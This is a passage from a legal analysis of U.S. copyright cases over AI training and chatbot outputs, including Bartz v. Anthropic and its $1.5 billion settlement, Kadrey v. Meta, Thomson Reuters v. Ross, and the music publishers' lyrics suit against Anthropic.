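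Judge Alsup also doubted, in a remark he said was unnecessary to his decision, that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was on sale, even if they immediately used the copy for a transformative purpose and then deleted it. He did not rely on Anthropic's bad faith, because under *Warhol* judges consider what a copier does with a work rather than the copier's motives. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, and left open whether other copies that engineers had made from the library were lawful.

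### The $1.5 billion settlement

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle the case before trial for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before costs and fees. American law lets copyright owners claim damages for each infringed work without proving what they lost, normally at least $750 and up to $150,000. Alsup had allowed three authors to bring a class action on behalf of hundreds of thousands of others. At the top rate, damages for the 482,460 books on the final list would have come to more than $72 billion.

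The list is much shorter than the seven million files, partly because the files included duplicates and partly because of the conditions for joining the class. A book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the agreement on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the books on the list, while only 1,802 belonged to owners who opted out. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), it is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

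The agreement covers Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. Class members keep any claims about Claude's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onward, so the agreement does not license future training.

Two law firms have appealed, but they challenge only the lawyers' fees, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Bartz settlement is in the books* (2026) puts the settlement's effective date at August 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic paid a $450 million instalment. The last $450 million is due by September 25, 2027, or earlier if Anthropic has a qualifying funding event, according to the lawyers' *Status Report* (2026) to the court. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, said that the administrator expected to send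 the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, in the week of November 23, 2026. The rest would follow Anthropic's final payment.

Because the settlement ended the lawsuit, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in this case. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, and Chhabria had already declined to.

### Llama and the shadow libraries

The thirteen authors who sued Meta included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. Meta had first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers mostly did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, because those rights belonged to individual authors, and only one publisher named a price. Meta had downloaded Library Genesis in October 2022 to find out whether its books were useful.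 In the spring of 2023, after staff took the matter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on them. Early in 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several such "shadow libraries". In all, Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

Meta had also trained Llama not to repeat its training data. Even with prompts designed to make a model do so, Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. The plaintiffs' expert reached that length in 60 percent of her tests with the version of Llama most prone to repetition, but nobody could use Llama to read the books.

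Chhabria found the first factor easy to decide. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while they use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write computer code. Some law professors supporting the plaintiffs had argued that training a model resembles a person reading, so Meta had used the books for their ordinary purpose. Chhabria replied that a person does not read by guessing a missing word, checking the answer and repeating the exercise billions of times. Alsup had used much the same comparison in Anthropic's favour, which suggests that it cannot settle much.

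He added that training a model designed to produce substitutes for the works it was trained on could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, because "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch."

The two judges disagreed most directly about piracy. Chhabria thought that calling a download piracy begs the question, because fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He reasoned that Meta's downloading shared the transformative purpose of the training, since Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries, which would almost certainly be fair use. He acknowledged that the researcher has less chance than Meta of getting the books elsewhere, and Alsup relied on that difference.

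The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Anthropic kept a general library for any future use, whereas the evidence showed that Meta had downloaded its copies for training or related tests. But the judges would probably disagree about a company that pirates a book, trains on it and deletes it the same day. On Alsup's view the company has infringed, while on Chhabria's it has probably made a fair use unless the authors can prove serious harm to their market, which takes more than one lost sale to an AI developer. Chhabria still thought the source of a copy could matter in some circumstances, for example if Meta's visits had brought a pirate site advertising income, but the authors had no evidence of this.

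Their claim that Meta had also distributed their books remained after the ruling because neither side had asked for judgment on it. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that can upload pieces of a file to other people while still downloading it. Two days after the ruling, Chhabria dismissed another claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because Meta's copying was fair use, according to *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025).

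### How lawful books could count as harm

Chhabria wrote that training a generative model on copyrighted works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. He considered the fourth fair use factor, market harm, more important than the first, and thought a highly transformative use could still fail to qualify as fair use if it did too much damage to the market for the originals.

He considered three ways in which training might do such damage. A model could reproduce the books, which Llama could not do to any meaningful extent. Training without permission could cost authors licence fees, but he rejected that loss as circular, since every fair use deprives an owner of a fee for that same use. The remaining possibility was market dilution, and his account of it runs as follows:

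1. A company copies books to train a model, and the model writes better long texts as a result.
2. People use the model to produce new books in a small fraction of the time and with little creative effort.
3. These books contain nothing that infringes, but they cover the same subjects or belong to the same genres as the originals. Some readers buy them instead, or never notice the originals among so many others.
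4. Authors earn less from the originals, and fewer people find it worthwhile to write such books.

Chhabria thought the harm would be uneven. Readers who want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would still buy it, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson could lose sales. He expected gardening guides, news articles and typical romance or spy novels to be vulnerable, and memoirs less so, because people read a memoir for the person who wrote it.

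This is also why Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write. He called the analogy "inapt" and said it was no reason for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis." Using books to teach children to write, he reasoned, does not give one person the means to generate countless competing works. Earlier courts had rarely needed to consider indirect competition because they were usually comparing an original with a single later work, which could divert only a few sales.

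### Why the authors lost anyway

The plaintiffs barely made this argument. They left it out of their complaint and their motion for summary judgment, relying instead on the two theories Chhabria rejected. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they briefly cited an expert report that mentioned AI-written books "flooding Amazon". According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria repeatedly asked about flooded markets at the hearing. By then the period for gathering evidence had closed.

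Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period shortly afterwards, and the plaintiffs offered no figures in reply. Meta had the burden of proof, but once a company produces evidence that it has done no harm, a plaintiff needs more than speculation to get to a jury. Chhabria also refused to presume harm. An appeals court had presumed it when the Internet Archive, an online library, let people download entire books, but in that case the judges had only to suppose that readers might prefer a free copy.

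He acknowledged that the result might be "in significant tension with reality." The ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) classed his prediction that most such training will be illegal as dicta, which are remarks that are not needed for the decision and are not binding. Alsup's remarks about a pirated copy that a company uses once and deletes are also dicta.

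### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had accepted that market dilution can count against fair use before Chhabria ruled. On May 9, 2025, about six weeks before the two rulings, it published a draft of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its study of generative AI training. Several groups had warned the Office about flooded markets, and the Association of American Publishers compared unlicensed training to forcing authors to subsidise their own competition. The Office read the fourth factor as covering any effect on the market for a work. It thought that the speed and scale of AI output put works of the same kind at serious risk, though it acknowledged that it was in uncharted territory. It also treated a developer's knowing use of pirated material as a point against fair use that does not decide the case, a position between those of the two judges.

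The Office advises Congress and registers copyrights, but it does not decide fair use disputes. The circumstances of publication also make the draft's authority harder to judge. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* notes that the draft came out less than 24 hours before the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. The Office had said it expected no substantive changes in the final version, but according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), it had still not issued one as of that July.

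### Does the dilution theory hold up?

The wording of the statute helps the theory, because the fourth factor does not say that the harm must come through a second infringement. The theory is also consistent with *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court said that only market substitution counts, because a reader who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one has made a substitution. Chhabria contrasted this with a savage parody, which does not replace the original.

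Meta answered that competition from books that copy nothing is legitimate in any quantity. Chhabria replied that the copying happened earlier, when the company reproduced whole books to build the model. Someone who reads a hundred spy novels and then writes one needs no defence, because reading is not copying, but a company that copied a hundred of them does. Under the fourth factor, courts have always considered what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. This seems right as an answer to the claim that dilution would give authors control of a genre, because they would gain a say over copies of their own books and anybody could still write in the genre.

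A stronger form of the objection concerns what the model takes from the books. Meta relied on two older cases in which video game companies copied a console maker's code, learned from it how to make compatible products, and then competed with the console maker. The Ninth Circuit accepted that competition. Chhabria distinguished the cases because those companies wanted only the functional parts of the code, whereas Llama benefits from authors' choice and order of words, which copyright protects. Yet a model that does not reproduce its training text gives the public mostly grammar, technique and style, and Chhabria himself held, under the first factor, that anyone may use style. An appeals court could reasonably decide that a model which learns from expression without reproducing it takes nothing the author owns, and that its competition is as legitimate as the video game companies' was.

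Chhabria also worried that a flood of AI books might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed. Congress has good reason to be concerned about this, but the fourth factor protects the market for the work that the defendant copied. A novelist who has published nothing has no such market, so harm to a new novelist counts only if her early books were in the training data.

Even if the theory survives on appeal, it will be difficult to prove. Chhabria said the Kadrey authors had not shown that Llama could write competing books (though he assumed it could or soon would), that such books competed with theirs in particular, or how many sales they were losing. He also said that the proper comparison is with a world in which companies train models only on material they may freely use. If a model trained on out-of-copyright books could flood the market nearly as well, copying the copyrighted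 ones caused little of the harm.

That comparison is the hardest part, but some of the evidence probably exists. Anthropic's engineers had tested the effect of training on more, fewer or different books, and a plaintiff who obtained similar results from a developer could show how much the copied books had improved the model's writing. Sales figures could test Chhabria's predictions about which books are at risk. If he is right, sales of gardening guides and romances should have suffered more than those of celebrity memoirs since capable models appeared. A single author's book adds almost nothing to a model, so she would need to rely on the combined effect of all such copying, which *Campbell* permits. Companies will also need newer evidence, because Meta's expert looked only at the period shortly after Llama 3 came out in April 2024.

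## A rival built from legal summaries: Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first American appeals court to decide whether copying works to train an AI system was fair use. Fifteen months after Alsup and Chhabria ruled in their trial court, it ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search engine. Ross's software generated no text, and Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case."

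### How headnotes became training data

A headnote is a short summary of one legal point in a court opinion. Westlaw puts the headnotes above the opinion and links each one to the passage it summarizes. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters pays lawyers to write the headnotes and claims copyright in them. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes the editors' instructions, under which a headnote should be no more than 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but still make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

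Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition with an idea for legal research without keywords. A lawyer typed a question in ordinary English, and the software returned passages from a bank of about ten million public opinions. To do this it had to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions, which worked with a subcontractor to write about 25,000 training memos:

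1. The drafter framed a legal question, often by adapting a Westlaw headnote.
2. The drafter added four to six passages from court opinions and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format, and its software learned from them what a responsive passage looks like.

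Ross thus drew on the Westlaw editors' judgment for both the wording of a question and its best answer, but the appeal concerned only the wording.

Ross priced its service in line with Westlaw's and ran advertisements comparing the two. Its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its platform the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

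Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts himself and limited his ruling to the 2,243 for which he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

### Judge Bibas changes his mind

That trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting temporarily in the Delaware trial court. In September 2023 he left most of the case to a jury. He thought fair use depended on what the software had done with the headnotes. The copying could be transformative if the software had used them only to learn patterns of language so that it could find quotations from judges, but not if it had used them to reproduce the editors' drafting. He compared the first possibility to video game companies' copying of a console maker's code. He also left the jury to weigh the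 effect on the market, including whether the public would gain more from protecting "a creator or a copier", a phrase that Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) quotes.

No jury heard the case. On February 11, 2025, Bibas decided most of the copyright issues himself. Klehr Harrison's *In a First-of-Its-Kind Ruling* reports that his opinion began with a saying that "a wise man knows when he is wrong." He no longer needed an expert or a jury to tell him whether the questions resembled the headnotes, because he considered himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes." He now gave much less weight to what went on inside the software than to what Ross had built with it. He wrote that Ross's use was not transformative because it had taken the headnotes to make it easier to develop a competing research tool.

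Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that the first and fourth fair use factors favored Thomson Reuters and the second and third favored Ross. Judges weigh the factors rather than count them, and Bibas gave the most weight to the fourth, the effect on the market. At the request of both sides, he then asked the Third Circuit to decide, before the rest of the case was finished, whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair.

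### Whether a headnote is original

American copyright law requires very little originality. A work is original if its author did not copy it and it shows some small spark of creativity. Ross argued that headnotes fail this test because Westlaw tells its editors to stay close to what the judge wrote.

The transcript from the Third Circuit (2026) shows that the judges were sceptical when they heard the appeal on June 11, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves asked whether a person who condenses ten pages of her writing into one has copied her. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, said no, but denied that headnotes were summaries of that kind. Judge Emil Bove turned to an example in Ross's brief that Ross regarded as a near-verbatim copy. He said that even there the editor had cut citations, picked three sentences from a paragraph and condensed them. He added that nobody thought this was a remarkable level of creativity.

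The panel held that it was enough, because an editor had decided which points of law mattered and how to express them. The panel did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a court's words verbatim is protected, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did. Bibas had gone further in 2025, reasoning that even choosing a quotation could be creative, and compared the editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut away from a block of marble. The appeal therefore tested Thomson Reuters' claim on its strongest headnotes, which had survived because their wording was unlike the opinions'.

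Some critics think the claim was weak even there. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen accused the court of getting merger wrong and doing a disservice to fair use. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the words would in effect mean owning the idea. The rule arguably covers headnotes, since an editor has few ways to state a point of law accurately in a sentence or two, and the law belongs to everyone. But Davies conceded at the hearing that Ross could have written its questions directly from the opinions. Ross did not need Westlaw's wording to express the same law, so merger is a hard argument for it to make.

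### A search engine that did Westlaw's job

On the first factor, Ross argued that it had used the headnotes for something Westlaw never does. Westlaw shows them to lawyers. Ross turned them into questions that taught software how legal language works, and its customers never saw the headnotes. Law professors, technology trade groups and Authors Alliance filed briefs calling this "highly transformative", according to Project DISCO, the blog of one of those trade groups.

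Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that the training step "arguably" made a slight difference, but focused on the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a platform for the same purpose. She called the purposes "highly similar" and the use "minimally transformative, at best" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

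Davies had struggled with the same point at the hearing. Bove asked him more than once how Ross's product differed from what a judge sees when logging into Westlaw. Davies replied that it worked differently inside, but that for a user looking for a case the two were "at some level" the same. He readily agreed that Ross was a direct competitor and said that the country should want competition.

Kagan had complained in *Warhol* that the answer to this question depends on how broadly a judge describes a use, and *Ross* is a good example. Teaching a machine legal language is very different from annotating an opinion, but the panel described the two uses in a way that made them nearly the same. It had a reason to prefer the broader description. Ross had advertised its product as a replacement for Westlaw, so it had little basis for objecting when judges compared the two services.

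The panel also distinguished the two lines of cases on which Ross relied. Google's book search gave people information about books that they could not get by reading them, and might lead them to buy one, while Ross's tool did not lead anyone to Westlaw. In the software cases, from the video game companies to *Google v. Oracle*, the copying was necessary to reach functional parts of a program that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but chose the headnotes to save time, and Montgomery-Reeves wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

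She added in a footnote that Ross's conduct counted against it, to whatever extent good faith still matters to fair use. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in the company, although it had heard that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had posed as a solo practitioner, and another had used a student account.

The second factor leaned slightly towards Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Bibas had counted the third factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour, but the panel disagreed. Ross stressed that it had used only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is about 22,400, ten times the number at issue, so the figure probably covers all the headnotes behind the memos.) The panel treated each headnote as a complete work. It also thought Ross had taken more than it needed, since the opinions were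 freely available and Ross's purpose was not transformative.

Competition also decided the fourth factor. Brinsa reports that Ross lost on it because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Davies had objected that the statute protects the market for "the copyrighted work", here a headnote, and that nobody buys a headnote. But headnotes are part of what Westlaw's subscribers pay for, which weakens the objection.

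A better objection builds on the concession that defeated Ross's necessity argument, that it could have written its questions from the opinions. Ross could then have launched much the same product without copying, only later and at greater expense, and the same law firms might have switched. On this view, the copying caused harm by giving Ross a head start, and not every lost customer can be attributed to it. Chhabria proposed the same kind of comparison for the books Meta used. But Ross had the burden of proving fair use, and a company that copied to save time would have difficulty showing that the head start made no difference.

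### Building standards that were also law

Davies had opened his argument with *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided on April 7, 2026, less than six months before it ruled against Ross. UpCodes had posted online word-for-word copies of some of the building standards that ASTM writes, and the court thought this was probably fair use. Davies reasoned that if anyone may publish whole standards verbatim, a company that shows the public none of the copied text should win easily.

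Thomson Reuters answered that lawmakers had made the standards part of the law, and UpCodes was telling people what the law required. Ross had copied private lawyers' analysis of the law rather than the law itself, which was in Ross's own database. UpCodes's use of the standards had a different purpose from ASTM's and was minimally commercial, and there was little evidence that ASTM had lost anything. *UpCodes* was also a ruling on a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the copying until trial, so the court decided only what was likely.

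Together, the two cases make it hard to say that fair use depends on whether the public sees the copied text, since UpCodes displayed all of it and probably acted lawfully, while Ross displayed none of it and lost. The purposes in *UpCodes* are also fairly similar if described as broadly as the panel described Ross's, because ASTM and UpCodes both supply builders with the standards they have to follow. The deciding factor in *UpCodes* seems to have been that citizens need to read the law that binds them. That need gives a copier the kind of reason *Warhol* calls for to take that exact text, and Ross offered no comparable reason for copying the headnotes.

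### Can a lost training fee count as harm?

In 2025 Bibas had found market harm beyond lost Westlaw subscriptions. He held that copying the headnotes affected a potential market for AI training data, and that Ross had not offered enough evidence that no such market could exist. Sag (2025) criticised this part of the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, and Davies argued before the appeals court that it was circular.

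Counting lost training fees as harm is circular. An owner loses a fee only if the developer owed one, and the developer owed one only if training without permission infringes. The court is using the fourth factor to decide whether it does. Every fair use leaves a licence fee unpaid, so if unpaid fees counted as harm, the factor would always favour the owner. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count such fees.

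The usual reply comes from a 1994 case in which the Second Circuit ruled that scientists at the oil company Texaco could not freely photocopy journal articles. The court counted lost fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed," and photocopying qualified because publishers already had a clearing house that sold permission. Under this rule, an author can point to the deals that AI developers have signed for similar text. The Copyright Office took roughly this position in its 2025 draft, which treats unlicensed training less favourably where licences are available.

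This reduces the circularity but doesn't eliminate it. A market can develop from legal uncertainty alone, because some companies buy licences out of fear of losing in court, and each licence then becomes evidence against the companies that didn't buy one.

A more convincing reply is to decide the first factor first. Courts have read *Campbell*'s exclusion of parody fees more broadly, to mean that owners cannot claim the market for transformative uses. If the use is not transformative, an unpaid fee is an ordinary loss. Davies accepted half of this argument when he told the judges that Ross's transformative purpose narrowed what they could consider under the fourth factor. But the fee then has little effect on the outcome, because a judge may count it only after the copier has lost the argument about purpose. *Kadrey* shows how much other kinds of market harm can still matter.

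Thomson Reuters had refused to license the headnotes to Ross, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, so it never stood to receive a fee from Ross. It had, however, trained its own AI search feature, WestSearch Plus, on the same headnotes. Bove raised this kind of evidence when Davies claimed that only Ross had ever used headnotes for AI, and Davies answered that Westlaw's tool was older technology and merely led users to other headnotes. An owner that already uses its material for training has a far less speculative interest than a novelist who hopes for an offer. But the value of that interest lies in keeping the material from rivals, so harm to it is the same as the harm to Westlaw's own business. The panel's finding that Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market supports its result on the fourth factor whether or not anyone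 can sell headnotes as training data.

### How far the ruling reaches

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI was not generative and would not create any new expression. Her court has not ruled on a system that does, on a product that does not compete with its source, or on novels or songs, which have a stronger claim to protection under the second factor than largely factual summaries. Brinsa warns against reading the opinion as a ruling on ChatGPT.

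The opinion's reasoning may still apply to other AI cases. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) makes that argument on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Lawyers expect the question of how far the opinion reaches to arise almost immediately in pending suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

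The court's decision to look past the training to the purpose of the finished product should worry developers most. Alsup and Chhabria also considered what Claude and Llama do, but those are general-purpose tools, and few people would use a chatbot in place of a biography. A company that trains a music generator on songs and sells its output as background music would be harder to distinguish from Ross. It would have to rely on the new expression in its output, an argument Ross could not make because its software produced none, and a copyright owner would certainly cite *Warhol* in reply.

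The remark about ease is harder to apply to language models. Ross had a free and complete alternative to the headnotes, as its lawyer admitted. A developer that wants modern prose has no equivalent stock of out-of-copyright text, although it can buy books or pay for licences. The Third Circuit's approach would at least require a developer to explain why it needed the particular works it copied. Alsup was satisfied with the answer that a model needs a great many books, but the Third Circuit may not be.

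For now the decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, while much of the litigation over generative AI is in California and New York. But many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there, so copyright owners who can choose where to sue have a new reason to consider Delaware.

Ross has kept fighting although its business closed five years ago. In October it asked for more time to seek a rehearing by the full court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing*, 2026), and in November it argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court denied the rehearing on December 2, 2026. Ross's lawyers say they will now ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the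 Supreme Court*, 2026). They normally have 90 days, which would run to March 2, 2027. The justices accept few petitions and often prefer to wait for a final judgment, which this case lacks because Bibas's ruling settled only part of Thomson Reuters's claims.

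## Lyrics and news in chatbot answers: Concord v. Anthropic and the OpenAI litigation

Two groups of plaintiffs object to what chatbots write. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California because Claude reproduced song lyrics, and newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York over ChatGPT's use of their articles and books. By contrast, Ross's customers saw only quotations from judges, and the authors who sued Anthropic and Meta never showed that a chatbot had given anyone a readable copy of their books. Neither the California judge nor the New York judge had ruled on fair use by late November 2026, so the fair use arguments below come from the parties' briefs unless a judge made them.

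### When an answer counts as a copy

A plaintiff can usually prove that a chatbot drew on her work, because the work was in the training data or on a page the system had just fetched. She must also prove substantial similarity, meaning the output takes enough of her protected expression for an ordinary reader to recognise it as hers. Federal courts in New York and California test this differently, and neither sets a minimum number of copied words. If a work mixes protected and unprotected material, New York's courts compare the works as a "more discerning observer" would, ignoring facts, ideas and stock elements. California's courts first compare specific elements, such as plot and dialogue, and then leave the overall impression to a jury.

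Fair use matters only once the plaintiff has proved this much. But in training, the developer copies whole works and needs fair use from the start, which is why Alsup and Chhabria could say so little about similarity.

Judge Sidney Stein, who handles the consolidated cases against OpenAI, has applied the test to summaries twice, with opposite results. In April 2025 he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, the publisher of Mother Jones, that ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles infringed. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the Center cannot bring the claim again (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025)). He reasoned that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas.

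In October 2025 the judge let the authors' claim go ahead. Comparing George R.R. Martin's novels with ChatGPT's summaries of them, he found that one summary conveyed the original's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes (IPWatchdog, *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*, 2025). The summaries left out many twists, but he called them "most certainly attempts at abridgment", as Law360 reported. He noted that the news summaries had differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure (Hussain and Gordils (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

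The two rulings are consistent, because a novelist invents her plot but a reporter does not invent the news. The first ruling does not make every news summary safe, though. In 1999 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Stein, ruled against a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business articles, because most of the abstracts followed the originals too closely.

In the second ruling, Stein decided only that a reasonable jury could find similarity, and he expressly took no view on fair use, so plot summaries on the internet may still be lawful. A reviewer who retells a plot to criticise it would still have a good defence. A chatbot that retells it for someone who wants to skip the book has a weaker one, and in 1993 the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a guidebook that recounted episodes of *Twin Peaks* in detail. Summaries may matter more to the authors than quotations,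 since OpenAI argues that at most 0.00007 percent of ChatGPT conversations reproduced text from their books, typically a few dozen words (MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026)).

Film studios have brought similar claims. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over images of characters such as Darth Vader. American courts protect a distinctive character even if nobody has copied a particular frame.

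### The 499 songs

Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023. Judge Eumi Lee refused them a preliminary injunction in March 2025 without deciding fair use. She said they were asking her to define a licensing market for AI training while that question "remains unsettled" (Brittain (2025)). A year later they asked her for summary judgment on 499 songs. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they complain of three kinds of output:

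1. **Lyrics on request.** The publishers' investigators asked Claude for the words of each of the 499 songs and received verbatim or nearly verbatim copies.
2. **Lyrics in answer to other requests.** Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of indirect prompts and requests for derivative works, sometimes mixing or garbling them.
3. **"New" lyrics.** Claude writes songs that copy no particular original but, the publishers argue, compete with human songwriters and dilute their market.

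Substantial similarity is hard to dispute for the lyrics Claude gave on request. The publishers can also point to an existing market, because they license lyrics to companies such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply search engines and lyric sites. A chatbot that reproduces a song's lyrics does the same job without paying. The publishers also quote testimony from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because that is against the law. His opinion does not bind a judge, but it would make a fair use defence of verbatim lyrics awkward.

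The argument about training is closer. Anthropic relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argues that lyrics came in with web text and that training Claude on them along with billions of other works was transformative. The publishers want Lee to look only at what Anthropic did with lyrics. They argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer questions about them, and that no evidence connects their songs to Claude's ability to write code or solve equations.

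In August the publishers added that Anthropic had undercut itself by denying any particular need for their lyrics, since under *Warhol* a copier that doesn't need a work has no justification for copying it (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)). The argument is awkward for Anthropic because, if lyrics did matter to Claude, the most likely reason is that they made it better at lyrics, which is the use the publishers object to. Two other courts have addressed the question, though neither binds Lee. Alsup's answer was that a developer who needs a great many texts need not justify each one, while the Third Circuit's remark in *Ross* that ease is no excuse for copying supports the publishers.

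Much will depend on whether Anthropic intended Claude to answer requests for lyrics or merely failed to prevent it. A company that collects billions of web pages has not chosen songs for any particular purpose. But the publishers contend that Anthropic's internal records show it meant Claude to handle such requests. If Lee agrees, *Bartz* will be of limited help to Anthropic, because Alsup was considering a model with no infringing outputs.

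### Two hearings in October

Lee heard the motions in an all-day session on October 21, 2026. She appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, while wondering aloud how to "slice and dice" the case (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said it was an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

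Remarks at a hearing are not rulings, and the one about mash-ups would be hard to turn into a holding. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lee, rejected fair use for a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*, partly because the book did not comment on Dr. Seuss. Sotomayor gave a remix of "Purple Rain" as an example of a use that needs a licence. A mash-up that makes fun of the songs has a better claim to fair use, but whether it does so may depend on the person who asked for it. A user who wants to mock two singers may type the same request as one who wants something to play at a wedding.

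Her difficulty with categories is central to the case because each category raises a different question. For lyrics Claude recites on request, the question is whether they substitute for the original, and for a mash-up, it is whether the new work comments on the original. A "new" song may not be substantially similar to any existing one, in which case it can count against Anthropic only as evidence that the training caused harm. The categories also matter to the training, because a judge who asks why Anthropic copied the lyrics has to know what Claude does with them.

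In a separate suit, which they value at $3 billion, the same publishers accuse Anthropic and Amodei of taking lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. That suit concerns mass copying of sheet music and songbooks (Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*). A judge dismissed its claims on November 4, 2026, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The dismissal does not affect the 499 songs.

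### Who makes the copy, the user or the company?

Anthropic has a defence to the output claims that does not rely on fair use. It argues that the person who types the prompt is the direct infringer. American courts hold a defendant directly liable only for "volitional" conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must cause the copying. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that when customers recorded television programmes on a cable company's remote servers, the customers, not the company, made the copies.

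The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training material, stored it and built the system that reproduces it. They argue that blaming users would punish people for infringements they never asked for and could not control. In an example from their original complaint, Claude answered a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

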